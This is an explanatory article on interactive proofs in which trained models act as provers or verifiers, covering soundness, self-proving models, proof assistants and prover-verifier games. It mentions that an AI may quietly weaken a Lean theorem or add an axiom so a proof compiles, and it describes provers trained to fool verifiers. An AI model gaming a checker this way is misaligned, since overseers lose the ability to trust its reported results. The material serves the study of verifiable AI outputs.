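# Interactive proofs with learned provers and verifiers

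## What do completeness and soundness promise, and what changes when a party is learned?

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The verifier has only modest computing power. It flips coins, asks questions, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take. AI researchers have adopted it because large trained models resemble provers in that they produce answers their users could not have found alone and often have no good way to check.

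Two versions of interactive proofs appeared in 1985. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, described proofs that carry a small probability of error and whose recipient has to ask questions instead of just reading. László Babai independently proposed "Arthur–Merlin games", in which Arthur, the verifier, questions the all-powerful Merlin. Merlin sees every coin toss Arthur makes, while the verifier in the other version may keep its tosses secret. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed that, despite this difference, both versions can prove exactly the same kinds of claims.

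### The two conditions

V is the verifier, P is a prover and x is a claim. An interactive proof must meet two conditions, with all probabilities taken over the coin tosses.

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover P* such that, for every true claim x, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P*] ≥ 1 − c.
- **Soundness:** for every false claim x and every prover P, Pr[V accepts x after talking to P] ≤ s.

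The soundness error s is the largest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept a false claim, and c is the corresponding error for true claims. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, takes c to be zero, while *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows any pair of errors with c + s < 1. This inequality rules out a verifier that ignores the conversation and accepts with probability q, because its errors, c = 1 − q and s = q, add up to 1. The verifier must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

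Soundness is a strong guarantee mostly because it covers every prover and every false claim. "Every prover" includes dishonest provers that have unlimited computing power or have read the verifier's source code. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989, journal version) states that the verifier does not need to trust the prover or know its program, and only has to trust its own coin flips. "Every false claim" means that there is no part of the input space where the check stops working unnoticed.

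Completeness is a much weaker condition than soundness. It requires only that one cooperative prover exist, and the definition doesn't specify how to build it. The two conditions are also asymmetric, because a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false when an incompetent prover can fail to prove a true one.

### An example with two graphs

The standard example comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in full in 1991. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows the right relabelling can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by handing it over. Proving that they are *not* isomorphic is harder, because the prover has to rule out every relabelling, and two graphs with 20 points each allow about 2.4 × 10^18. Goldreich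 and colleagues knew of no short written proof that would work for every pair. As of October 7, 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated theorems that includes answers to many old questions in theoretical computer science, contained no result on the complexity of graph isomorphism.

A conversation gets around the problem. Call the graphs G0 and G1. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and one round goes like this:

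1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose G0 or G1.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it believes H came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches the coin and rejects otherwise.

Suppose first that the claim is true. For example, let G0 be four points joined in a row and G1 a star, with one point joined to the other three. Relabeling the points can't turn a row into a star, so the prover can always tell which graph H came from and answer correctly. Completeness therefore holds with no error. For large graphs this may take an enormous search, but the definition doesn't limit the prover's computing time.

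Now suppose that the claim is false and that both graphs are rows of four points with different labels. Randomly relabelling either row gives H the same probability distribution, so given H, the chance that the coin came up heads is still 1/2. Whatever the prover replies, it matches the coin with probability at most 1/2. This completes the soundness proof, which holds however clever the prover is, because H contains no information about the coin.

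A soundness error of 1/2 is poor, so the verifier repeats the round with fresh coins and accepts only if every reply is right. After k independent rounds the error is 1/2^k, so twenty rounds bring it to about one in a million. Multiplying the errors is valid because each new coin is independent of the earlier ones, but it would not be valid for errors with a common cause. If a protocol can also err on true claims, Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier repeat it and take a majority vote.

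The verifier is convinced, although it received only bits it already had. A proof that conveys nothing except the truth of the claim is called "zero-knowledge", and the original purpose of the 1985 paper was to measure how much knowledge a proof gives away. This protocol is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows it. A dishonest verifier could send a third graph and learn something new from the prover's reply.

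### Why conversation helps

Before 1985 the usual model of an efficiently checkable claim was the class NP, which contains the claims with a short written proof that a checker can read quickly, without using randomness. Take a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. To show that some setting of the variables makes it true, the prover sends the setting. To show that no setting does, the prover could send the full truth table, but Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) note in *iSMC* that a polynomial-time verifier could not read all of it. Any other written format would also give some formulas proofs that take too long to check, unless NP equals coNP (the class of claims whose negations are in NP), and most complexity theorists doubt that it does.

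Conversation alone would not fix this. If the verifier flips no coins, the prover can work out every question in advance and write down the whole exchange, which is then an ordinary NP proof. Coins make the questions unpredictable. To go beyond NP, the verifier also has to tolerate some soundness error, because interactive proofs that never accept a false claim exist only for problems in NP, as Goldreich and colleagues point out. The verifier in the graph example can therefore shrink the one-in-a-million risk but not remove it unless someone finds short written proofs for the problem.

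The extra power turned out to be very large. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Showing that PSPACE contains IP is simple, because a machine with that much memory can search all possible conversations and find the prover's best strategy. Showing that IP contains PSPACE requires arithmetization, which turns logic into algebra. For example, the formula "x or y" becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, which equals 1 when either variable is 1 and 0 when both are 0. The verifier can then pick values of x and y at random from a huge range, including values such as 5,017 that have no logical meaning, and ask about the polynomial there.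 Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly catch a prover that lies about the polynomial.

Gozon and Tian caution that the theorem may be hard to apply to language models. The messages in these proofs are coefficients of polynomials, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to be good at producing them.

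A verifier can check still more claims with a second prover. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a verifier who questions two provers separately, with no communication between them, can check any claim in NEXP, the class whose written proofs may be exponentially long. Each prover has to commit to an answer without knowing what the verifier asked the other, so the verifier can test their answers for consistency.

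### Proofs and arguments

Soundness in the full sense holds against provers of unlimited computational power. Many protocols in practical use guarantee only that an *efficient* prover has at most a small probability of getting a false claim accepted. Such a protocol is called an argument, and Goldreich and colleagues describe cheating in one as "infeasible (not impossible)".

An example with locked boxes shows where the difference can arise. Suppose a prover claims that it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It puts each point's colour in a locked box and sends all the boxes to the verifier. The verifier picks a line at random, the prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. If no proper colouring exists, at least one line must fail the check, so in a graph with 100 lines the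 verifier catches the lie with probability at least 1/100 per round. Repeating this for 10,000 independent rounds with freshly locked boxes brings the error below e^−100. In software the boxes are cryptographic commitments. Some kinds of commitment make it impossible to change the contents after locking, while others make it only computationally hard. A prover able to change them could wait for the verifier's choice and then show two different colours every time. With the second kind, the protocol is therefore an argument, because its soundness depends on the assumption that changing the contents is hard.

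Such assumptions can fail. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes. They said that the flaws had always been there, and that the US government's post-quantum standards do not share them because they are built on different mathematics. An argument that relies on a flawed scheme can therefore look sound for years because nobody has found the attack. The graph protocol does not have this risk, since its soundness depends only on probability.

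### Provers that can actually run

A protocol can be complete even if its honest prover would need longer than the age of the universe to run, but such a prover is of little use. This is why researchers study doubly efficient protocols, where the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work still. The polynomial limit applies only to the *honest* prover, so a doubly efficient proof can still be sound against cheaters of unlimited power, unlike an argument, which is sound only against cheaters with limited computing power.

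The model checker that Czerner and colleagues built is a practical example of this division of labour. A model checker is a program that decides whether a system design meets a specification. Theirs solves the problem and then uses the polynomial technique to prove the answer to a separate verifier. In their experiments, proving took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving, and the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, although the prover's time limit was 15 minutes. The soundness error never exceeded 2.54 × 10^−7. However, the solver ran on average 5.84 times slower than a standard tool. The system is not doubly efficient, because model checking can take exponential time, but an honest party that can solve the problem can also prove the answer in reasonable extra time, which is what matters to a user.

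### What learning changes

None of these parties was a trained model. Gozon and Tian restate the two conditions for a model f that is meant to match a correct function f*. The claim is now that the model's output on input x is correct, or f(x) = f*(x). Completeness means that some honest prover can get the correct output accepted on every input. Soundness means that on every input, no prover can get an incorrect output accepted with probability above s. The definition is formally the same as before, but when training has to supply one of the parties, it delivers something weaker in three ways.

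**The guarantee covers inputs drawn from a distribution instead of every input.** Developers train and test a model on examples drawn from some source, and the resulting guarantee is that the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input from that source. This is an average-case guarantee, whereas the graph protocol's is worst-case. Gozon and Tian compare it to a risky operation with a mortality rate of 1 in 100, where the patient knows the rate but wants to know whether they will be the one who dies.

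The same number can mean different things under the two kinds of guarantee. In the graph protocol, the probability comes from the verifier's fresh coin flips, so it applies to any pair of graphs, including one chosen by an adversary. A model that is 99% accurate may instead be wrong every time on 1% of inputs, and an adversary who finds those inputs can use only those. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a verifier that checks code. If it is trained to do well on average, it will probably judge a new program correctly, but a prover may still be able to fool it with certain faulty programs. They would prefer to minimise the worst-case error, but a trainer can measure that only on the available examples.

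**A learned verifier is tested only against the provers that someone found.** Nobody can test a network against every possible prover, but a developer can train a prover to fool the verifier, or search for attacks in some other way, and record how often they succeed. A single successful attack refutes soundness, whereas a failed search might only have been too short. Arguments also restrict the class of provers, but anyone can state and examine the restriction, which is to efficient provers, given that a certain problem is hard. The set of attacks found by a training run has no such description, and it can grow as soon as someone trains a stronger prover.

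The soundness proof for the graph protocol takes only a few lines because the verifier is a short algorithm whose every step can be inspected. A trained network with billions of parameters gives no comparable starting point for a proof, so its developers measure its errors instead. Very low error rates take many trials to establish. If 1,000 independent attempts to fool a network all fail, the usual 95% confidence bound on its error rate is about 3 in 1,000. To match the one-in-a-million bound that the graph protocol gets from twenty coin flips, a tester would need around three million attempts, none of which fooled the network, and the bound would still apply only to the inputs and provers in the test.

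A learned verifier is useful for the many claims that nobody can write a verifier for by hand. Hammond and Adam-Day consider programming tasks specified partly in ordinary language and partly by unstated knowledge about the world, where writing a formal specification is impractical. They hypothesise that interactive proofs will scale best to real systems if the verifier learns the protocol. Gozon and Tian mention a similar difficulty with questions such as what to say to one's professor, for which there is no formal statement of the correct answer.

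How much of the guarantee remains depends on which party is learned. If the prover in the graph protocol is a neural network, soundness is unchanged because it already holds against every prover. Completeness is weaker, because the network may fail to tell some pairs of graphs apart. If the verifier is a neural network, both completeness and soundness have to be measured.

A person can also take part in the checking. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) describes debates in which two competing provers address a verifier that can query a human "oracle", a source of answers it cannot inspect. Sometimes the claim concerns a whole model instead of one answer. In PAC verification, which Hammond and Adam-Day mention as related work, the verifier checks whether the prover has produced a predictor close to the best one available.

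| Arrangement | Typical claim | Basis for completeness | Basis for soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prover, fixed verifier | This output is correct | Acceptance rate on inputs from a distribution | Proof, for every input and every prover |
| Learned prover, learned verifier | This code meets its specification | Measurement on test inputs | Measurement, against the provers that someone found |
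| Human verifier, or human oracle | This answer agrees with human judgment | Proof or experiment, given reliable human answers | Proof or experiment, given reliable human answers |
| Whole model as the object of the claim | This predictor is close to the best available | Proof, with an allowance for sampling error | Proof, with an allowance for sampling error |

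## What is guaranteed when the prover is learned and the verifier is a proved algorithm?

Because a soundness proof covers every prover, training the prover can only affect how often it proves true statements. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory on this asymmetry. Its "self-proving model" answers a question and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The work appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

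### Correct answers and proved answers

Let μ be a distribution over inputs, F* the function that gives the correct output, and P a model. Pick a random input x from μ and let y be the model's output on it. The model is α-correct if

Pr[y = F*(x)] ≥ α.

Ordinary benchmark accuracy is an estimate of this probability. Verifiability is the probability that the model also gets its output past the verifier V:

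ver(P) = Pr[V accepts (x, y) after talking to P].

A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. Such a model must also be correct almost that often. Whenever V accepts, the output is either correct or incorrect, and soundness limits the probability of accepting an incorrect one to the soundness error s. So

β ≤ Pr[V accepts] ≤ Pr[y is correct] + s,

and therefore Pr[y is correct] ≥ β − s. A model that convinces the verifier 96% of the time, with a soundness error of one in a million, is correct at least 95.9999% of the time. Nothing similar holds in the other direction, because a model can know an answer without being able to prove it.

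The formula for verifiability does not include F*, so a developer can estimate β by running V on fresh inputs without knowing the right answers. Once V has been proved to be a sound verifier for F*, this estimate also gives a lower bound on accuracy.

The bound s applies to every question, so a user with one particular question gets a stronger guarantee than an average. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's proofs may fail every time, but the user can see that they failed.

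The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be as large as s/β, so accepted answers from a model that rarely proves anything deserve suspicion. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer fails the check should sample another one or find a better model. If s is one in a million, allowing a thousand attempts raises the risk of accepting a wrong answer to as much as about one in a thousand.

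The definition also covers approximate answers. When the task is to count the primes up to some number below a billion, for example, a user might tolerate an error of up to 100. The verifier must then be able to accept exact counts and must reject counts that are off by more than 100, but it may accept or reject counts in between. The same difference, β − s, bounds the probability that the count is within 100 of the exact one.

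### The greatest common divisor protocol

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. To prove it, the model sends two coefficients, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

It also checks that 53 divides both inputs, which it does, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

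Given inputs a and b, the prover sends a positive number y, which it claims is their GCD, and coefficients m and n. The verifier accepts if y = m·a + n·b and y divides both a and b. Let g be the true GCD. If the checks pass, y is a common divisor of a and b, so it can't be larger than g. Since g divides a and b, it also divides m·a + n·b, which is y, so y can't be smaller than g and must equal it. This argument doesn't depend on how the coefficients were chosen, so the soundness error is exactly zero.

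For the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the false answer 51 fails because it does not divide 212. The answer 1 divides both numbers, but every integer combination of them is a multiple of 53, so no coefficients can produce 1. The answer 106 equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it does not divide 159.

The verifier needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder. The honest prover finds the coefficients with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps track of the results. The example is a modest test of interactive proofs, because the verifier sends no questions and uses no randomness, which makes this an ordinary written proof. Finding a GCD also doesn't require a neural network, since Euclid's algorithm is already very fast. The example can still test whether a network learns to prove things at all.

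### Learning from accepted proofs

The verifier's decision is a yes or no from an arbitrary program, so a trainer can't differentiate it to see which change in the model's parameters would help. Transcript Learning avoids this problem by imitation. A transcript is the record of one exchange, with the answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input from μ and obtain a transcript for it that the verifier accepts.
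2. For every token (chunk of text) that the prover sent, compute the probability αₛ that the model would have produced it, given everything before it.
3. Change the parameters θ by λ · (∏ αₛ) · (Σ ∇ log αₛ), where λ is the learning rate.

The sum is the direction that makes the prover's tokens more likely, and the product is the probability that the model reproduces all of them. Together they give, on average, the gradient of the "agreement" A(θ), the probability that the model's side of the transcript matches the honest prover's exactly. Because the verifier accepts every transcript in the training data, agreement is a lower bound on verifiability, and raising agreement raises that bound. The bound may be well below the true value. For example, 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 is also 53, so a model that sent 4 and −5 would convince the verifier, but its answer would not count towards agreement if the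 transcript had 1 and −1.

The method needs a supply of accepted transcripts. If the proof system is doubly efficient, the trainer can run the honest prover. Otherwise, it may be possible to start with a solution and construct a problem that fits it. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where one needs a large prime p together with the factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard in general, but it's easy to choose the factors first, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. Problems generated this way may differ from those that users bring, and a model may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

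Amit and colleagues also prove that Transcript Learning works under certain conditions:

- The agreement A(θ) is concave in the parameters, so that climbing uphill can't get stuck on a minor peak.
- The log-probabilities of the model's tokens change at a rate of at most B₁ as the parameters move.
- Some setting of the parameters, of size at most B₂, already has agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

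Then training on N ≥ 4·C²·B₁²·B₂²/ε² transcripts gives a model whose expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε. Half of the allowed error ε covers the errors that even the best available parameters make, and the other half covers how far training may fall short of those parameters. Cutting ε from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many transcripts if the other quantities stay the same.

The theorem's weakest assumption is concavity, which deep networks do not generally satisfy. Amit and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the theorem as a guide to the simple case. If the theorem's assumptions fail, training may produce a poor prover, but this does not endanger the user.

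### Learning from the verifier's decision

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) does not need honest transcripts. The model answers a question, and the trainer runs the verifier against it. If the verifier accepts, the trainer updates the parameters to make that whole exchange more likely; otherwise it makes no update. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability, so training rewards any valid proof, including 4 and −5 in the example above.

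RLVF requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, because a network that has never produced a valid proof gets no signal about how to find one. Amit and colleagues therefore start with Transcript Learning and switch to RLVF once the model can prove a fair share of its answers. They have no convergence theorem for RLVF, which belongs to a family of reinforcement learning methods whose convergence is still being actively researched.

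They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), now widely used on language models, as RLVF with an extra term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The training loop is much the same, but RLVR doesn't automatically provide the same guarantee. If the reward program compares answers with an answer key, it can't check the answer to a user's question that has no key. A user gets soundness only if the reward program is a verifier with a soundness proof and is still available after training.

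### What a small transformer learned

Amit and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network from scratch on pairs of integers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 pairs not used in training. With Transcript Learning alone, the network was almost always right but could prove only 60.3% of its answers.

Amit and colleagues then trained the prover to write out intermediate steps, a method they call Annotated Transcript Learning. The training text includes the first few steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm before the final coefficients. For 46 and 39, five steps lead to the coefficients −11 and 13, and −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. A simple program removes the steps before the proof goes to the verifier, so the verifier and its soundness are unaffected. The 2024 version of the paper reports 96.7% verifiability with annotations for a model with 6.7 million parameters. The latest version reports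 96.0% and 6.3 million parameters, and adds a result for RLVF. The difference in verifiability is within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test.

| Training (latest version) | Correct | Correct and proved | Share of rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
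| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if both describe the same outputs. It matters to a user because acceptance settles whether an answer is correct, but a rejected answer may still be correct. With plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected about 40 of every 100 answers, and only about one of those 40 was wrong. With annotations, about a third of the rejected answers were wrong, so rejection became a useful warning. Learning to prove lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

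RLVF took four million iterations over a month and four days on one graphics card, while a run with annotations took about 75 minutes. For this task, showing the network some of the working was clearly better than letting it search. The paper gives RLVF's starting verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another, and its final figure as either 78.3% or 79.3%.

Every model did better than it could have by only memorising how to carry out the steps it was shown, since it would then have failed on pairs for which the algorithm needs more steps than the annotations contained. The models had therefore learned something further, though the experiment doesn't identify what. Annotations also made training much more successful despite lengthening the transcripts, whereas in the convergence theorem the number of samples grows with the square of the proof's length. This doesn't contradict the theorem,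 which gives only a sufficient number of samples for networks that meet its conditions, but the theorem would be a poor guide to choosing a proof format.

Verifiability, and therefore completeness, also depended on the base in which the numbers were written. The main experiments used base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Among 68 bases compared, those with more distinct prime factors gave verifiability a few percentage points higher. Amit and colleagues also needed a separate model for each task, and they leave to future work a single model that can prove its answers to many verifiers.

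### Proof assistants as fixed verifiers

The same arrangement already exists on a far larger scale in proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq. These are programs for writing mathematics in a formal language, and their core, called the kernel, checks every logical step. The kernel is a fixed verifier that receives one long message, the formal proof. Amit and colleagues count models trained to write Lean proofs as self-proving models for one particular proof system. Proofs in ordinary language have no kernel, so checking them automatically requires a learned verifier.

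Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing formal proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their hallucinations do no harm. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. This is a practical consequence of soundness, which holds against every prover. The guarantee depends on the checker's kernel having no exploitable bugs. It helps that the kernel is small compared with the proofs it checks, and that a second, independently written kernel can check the same proof.

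Formal proofs have become much longer. Georges Gonthier's landmark 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem took about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic says that about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines come from failed early attempts. These lines make the proof harder for people to read, but they don't stop the kernel from checking it.

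*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring completeness, with AI agents as the prover in 100 test cases. In 36 cases the agent submits a single certificate, and in 40 it answers a verifier over several rounds. The other 24 use established tools, namely Lean, the program verifier Dafny, and DRAT, a format for proving that a logical formula has no solution. The verifiers' soundness error is at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million.

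Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62.0 cases, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41.3. The gap was widest on the multi-round cases, where Sol passed 21.0 of 40 and Terra passed 9.3. Many failures had little to do with mathematics. Across those 40 cases, practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or the tools, appeared in 17.5% of Sol's runs and 45% of Terra's. Sol failed 8 of the cases despite finding the right method.

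Advice helped Terra in proportion to how specific it was, with one exception:

- Without advice it passed 9 of the 40 multi-round cases.
- With practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit, it passed 14.
- With a general mathematical direction it still passed 9.
- With an account of how each instance was constructed and a strategy for solving it, it passed 22.

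For graph non-isomorphism, one of the problems in the set, the general hint was to look for an invariant, a property that relabelling cannot change. The expert hint described the local structure to look for and the calculation to do on it. An all-powerful prover doesn't need such hints, and the textbook definition doesn't include them, but for many true claims they determine whether a learned prover with a time limit finds a proof.

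Shu and colleagues kept only cases that Sol could finish within ten minutes when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and that at least one weaker model failed, so the scores are not general pass rates. The agents also depended heavily on writing and running code. On 18 of the certificate cases, removing their tools cut Sol's passes from 12 to 2. None of this affects soundness, because the verifier applies the same check whether a message came from the network or from a program the network wrote.

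Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries already in use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by "fuzzing", or feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash.

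A fuzz test provides evidence about the inputs it tried. The new proofs cover every input up to a size limit, which is the same step from average-case to worst-case that Amit and colleagues wanted for model outputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

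### The specification gap

A crash-free program can still be useless. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle and exited normally would satisfy such a theorem, unless the test program happened to check the picture. The checker certifies a formal statement, but its soundness does not guarantee that the statement captures what people wanted.

Even for a greatest common divisor (GCD), the model can prove a correct claim that doesn't answer the question. Suppose two buses leave a station together, one every 212 minutes and the other every 159, and someone asks a model when they will next leave together. The model treats this as a GCD problem, answers 53 and proves it. The verifier correctly accepts, because 53 is the GCD, but the buses next leave together after 636 minutes. The model made the error when it translated the question into a formal claim, before the protocol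 began.

A Lean file may compile even though a person or an AI has quietly weakened the theorem or added an axiom. Software can catch some of these changes. *Updates* (2026), a blog post on AI-written Lean proofs, warns that many newcomers may not know the pitfalls of trusting a proof just because it compiles. Its author keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them. Anthropic ran similar checks for Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

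Such a comparison requires a trusted statement. Fermat's theorem has a one-line statement that mathematicians have known for centuries, but most software has no equivalent. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise a piece of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct, since a checked proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the logical point is still valid.

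Models can also write the specifications. In an evaluation of Claude Code summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of a benchmark's problems. The benchmark's own scoring, which looks for equivalence with a reference specification, also accepted 81.3%. Without a reference, somebody has to judge whether a specification is valid, and that judgement is much less definite than the kernel's acceptance or rejection of a proof.

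*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. An agent guided by humans writes the specification, and autonomous agents then search for proofs, which count only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved version. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. However, the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics being correct. If one of those lines misdescribes the processor or the security goal, the kernel will still accept the proofs.

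## Can two trained networks arrive at a sound proof system?

When nobody can write a verifier by hand, developers can train one against an untrustworthy prover and hope it learns a sound way of checking. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed a game for training a prover and a verifier, and worked out when its stable outcomes are proof systems. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the game has since been used mainly to train models to produce outputs that a weaker verifier can check more easily.

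### The two losses

The game starts with an input x, such as an image, and a yes-or-no question about it. The correct answer y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover sends a single message z, and the verifier assigns a probability p_v to each answer. The verifier can't ask questions, so the game is closer to a written NP proof than to a conversation.

Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss:

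- **Verifier:** L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)]
- **Prover:** L_p = E[−log p_v(1 | x, z)]

E stands for the average over inputs and messages. The quantity −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The verifier therefore has a low loss when it puts a high probability on the correct answer. The prover has a low loss when the verifier puts a high probability on "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

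Suppose the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. If there is no blue plus, the verifier's loss is about 0.11 and the prover's is 2.30. If there is one, both losses are 2.30, and a more convincing message would lower both.

The prover always argues for "yes" so that training can produce both completeness and soundness. When a claim is true, the verifier is also rewarded for answering "yes", so the prover learns to supply proofs, as completeness requires. When the claim is false, the prover is rewarded for fooling the verifier, so it learns to cheat and the verifier has to learn to resist, as soundness requires. If training instead rewarded the prover for helping on every input, it would never try to cheat, and nothing would train the verifier to resist.

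The verifier also has to be too weak to solve the problem alone, or it could ignore the prover. Anil and colleagues argue that this is easy to arrange for hard problems. In the subset-sum problem, for example, the question is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. A small network may be unable to search all the subsets but still able to add up the one the prover points to.

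### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Each network's best strategy depends on the other's, so the analysis focuses on equilibria, pairs of strategies at which the game can settle. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first to the strategy that serves it best, given that the follower will see it and respond as well as it can.

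In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala illustrate the difference with a small game. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player expects Up and picks Left, so the row player gets 2. If the row player instead commits to Down in advance, the column player's best reply is Right, and the row player gets 3. Committing to a fair coin flip between Up and Down leaves the column player indifferent between Left and Right. If the column player breaks ties in the row player's favor, as theorists usually assume, the row player then averages 3.5. Los Angeles International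 Airport has used a system based on this kind of calculation to place road checkpoints at random.

A verifier can gain from commitment in the same way. If it commits to accepting only valid proofs, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists.

### Eight orders of play

In the prover-verifier game, each player moves by choosing a strategy, which for a network means its weights. The prover and the verifier can move at the same time, or either can move first, and they can learn the problem (the input and its correct answer) before, between or after their moves. That gives eight versions of the game. For each one, Anil and colleagues asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is such a protocol.

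| Order of play | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No | The pair may never coordinate |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover withholds all information |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
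| Problem, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |

If the verifier's strategy can depend on the specific problem, it can be "always answer yes" when the correct answer is yes and "always answer no" otherwise. The verifier is then right without looking at any proof, but the same strategy would be useless on the next problem. A verifier has to learn to check proofs only if the same weights must work on problems it has not yet seen.

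A prover that moves first can do best by revealing nothing. In one example game, the input is a random bit, "yes" is correct when the bit is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover moves first and can either report the bit or always send an uninformative 2. If it reports the bit, the verifier learns to read the report and gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If it always sends 2, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 1/2 every time, and the prover's loss is only about 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying the truth in noise.

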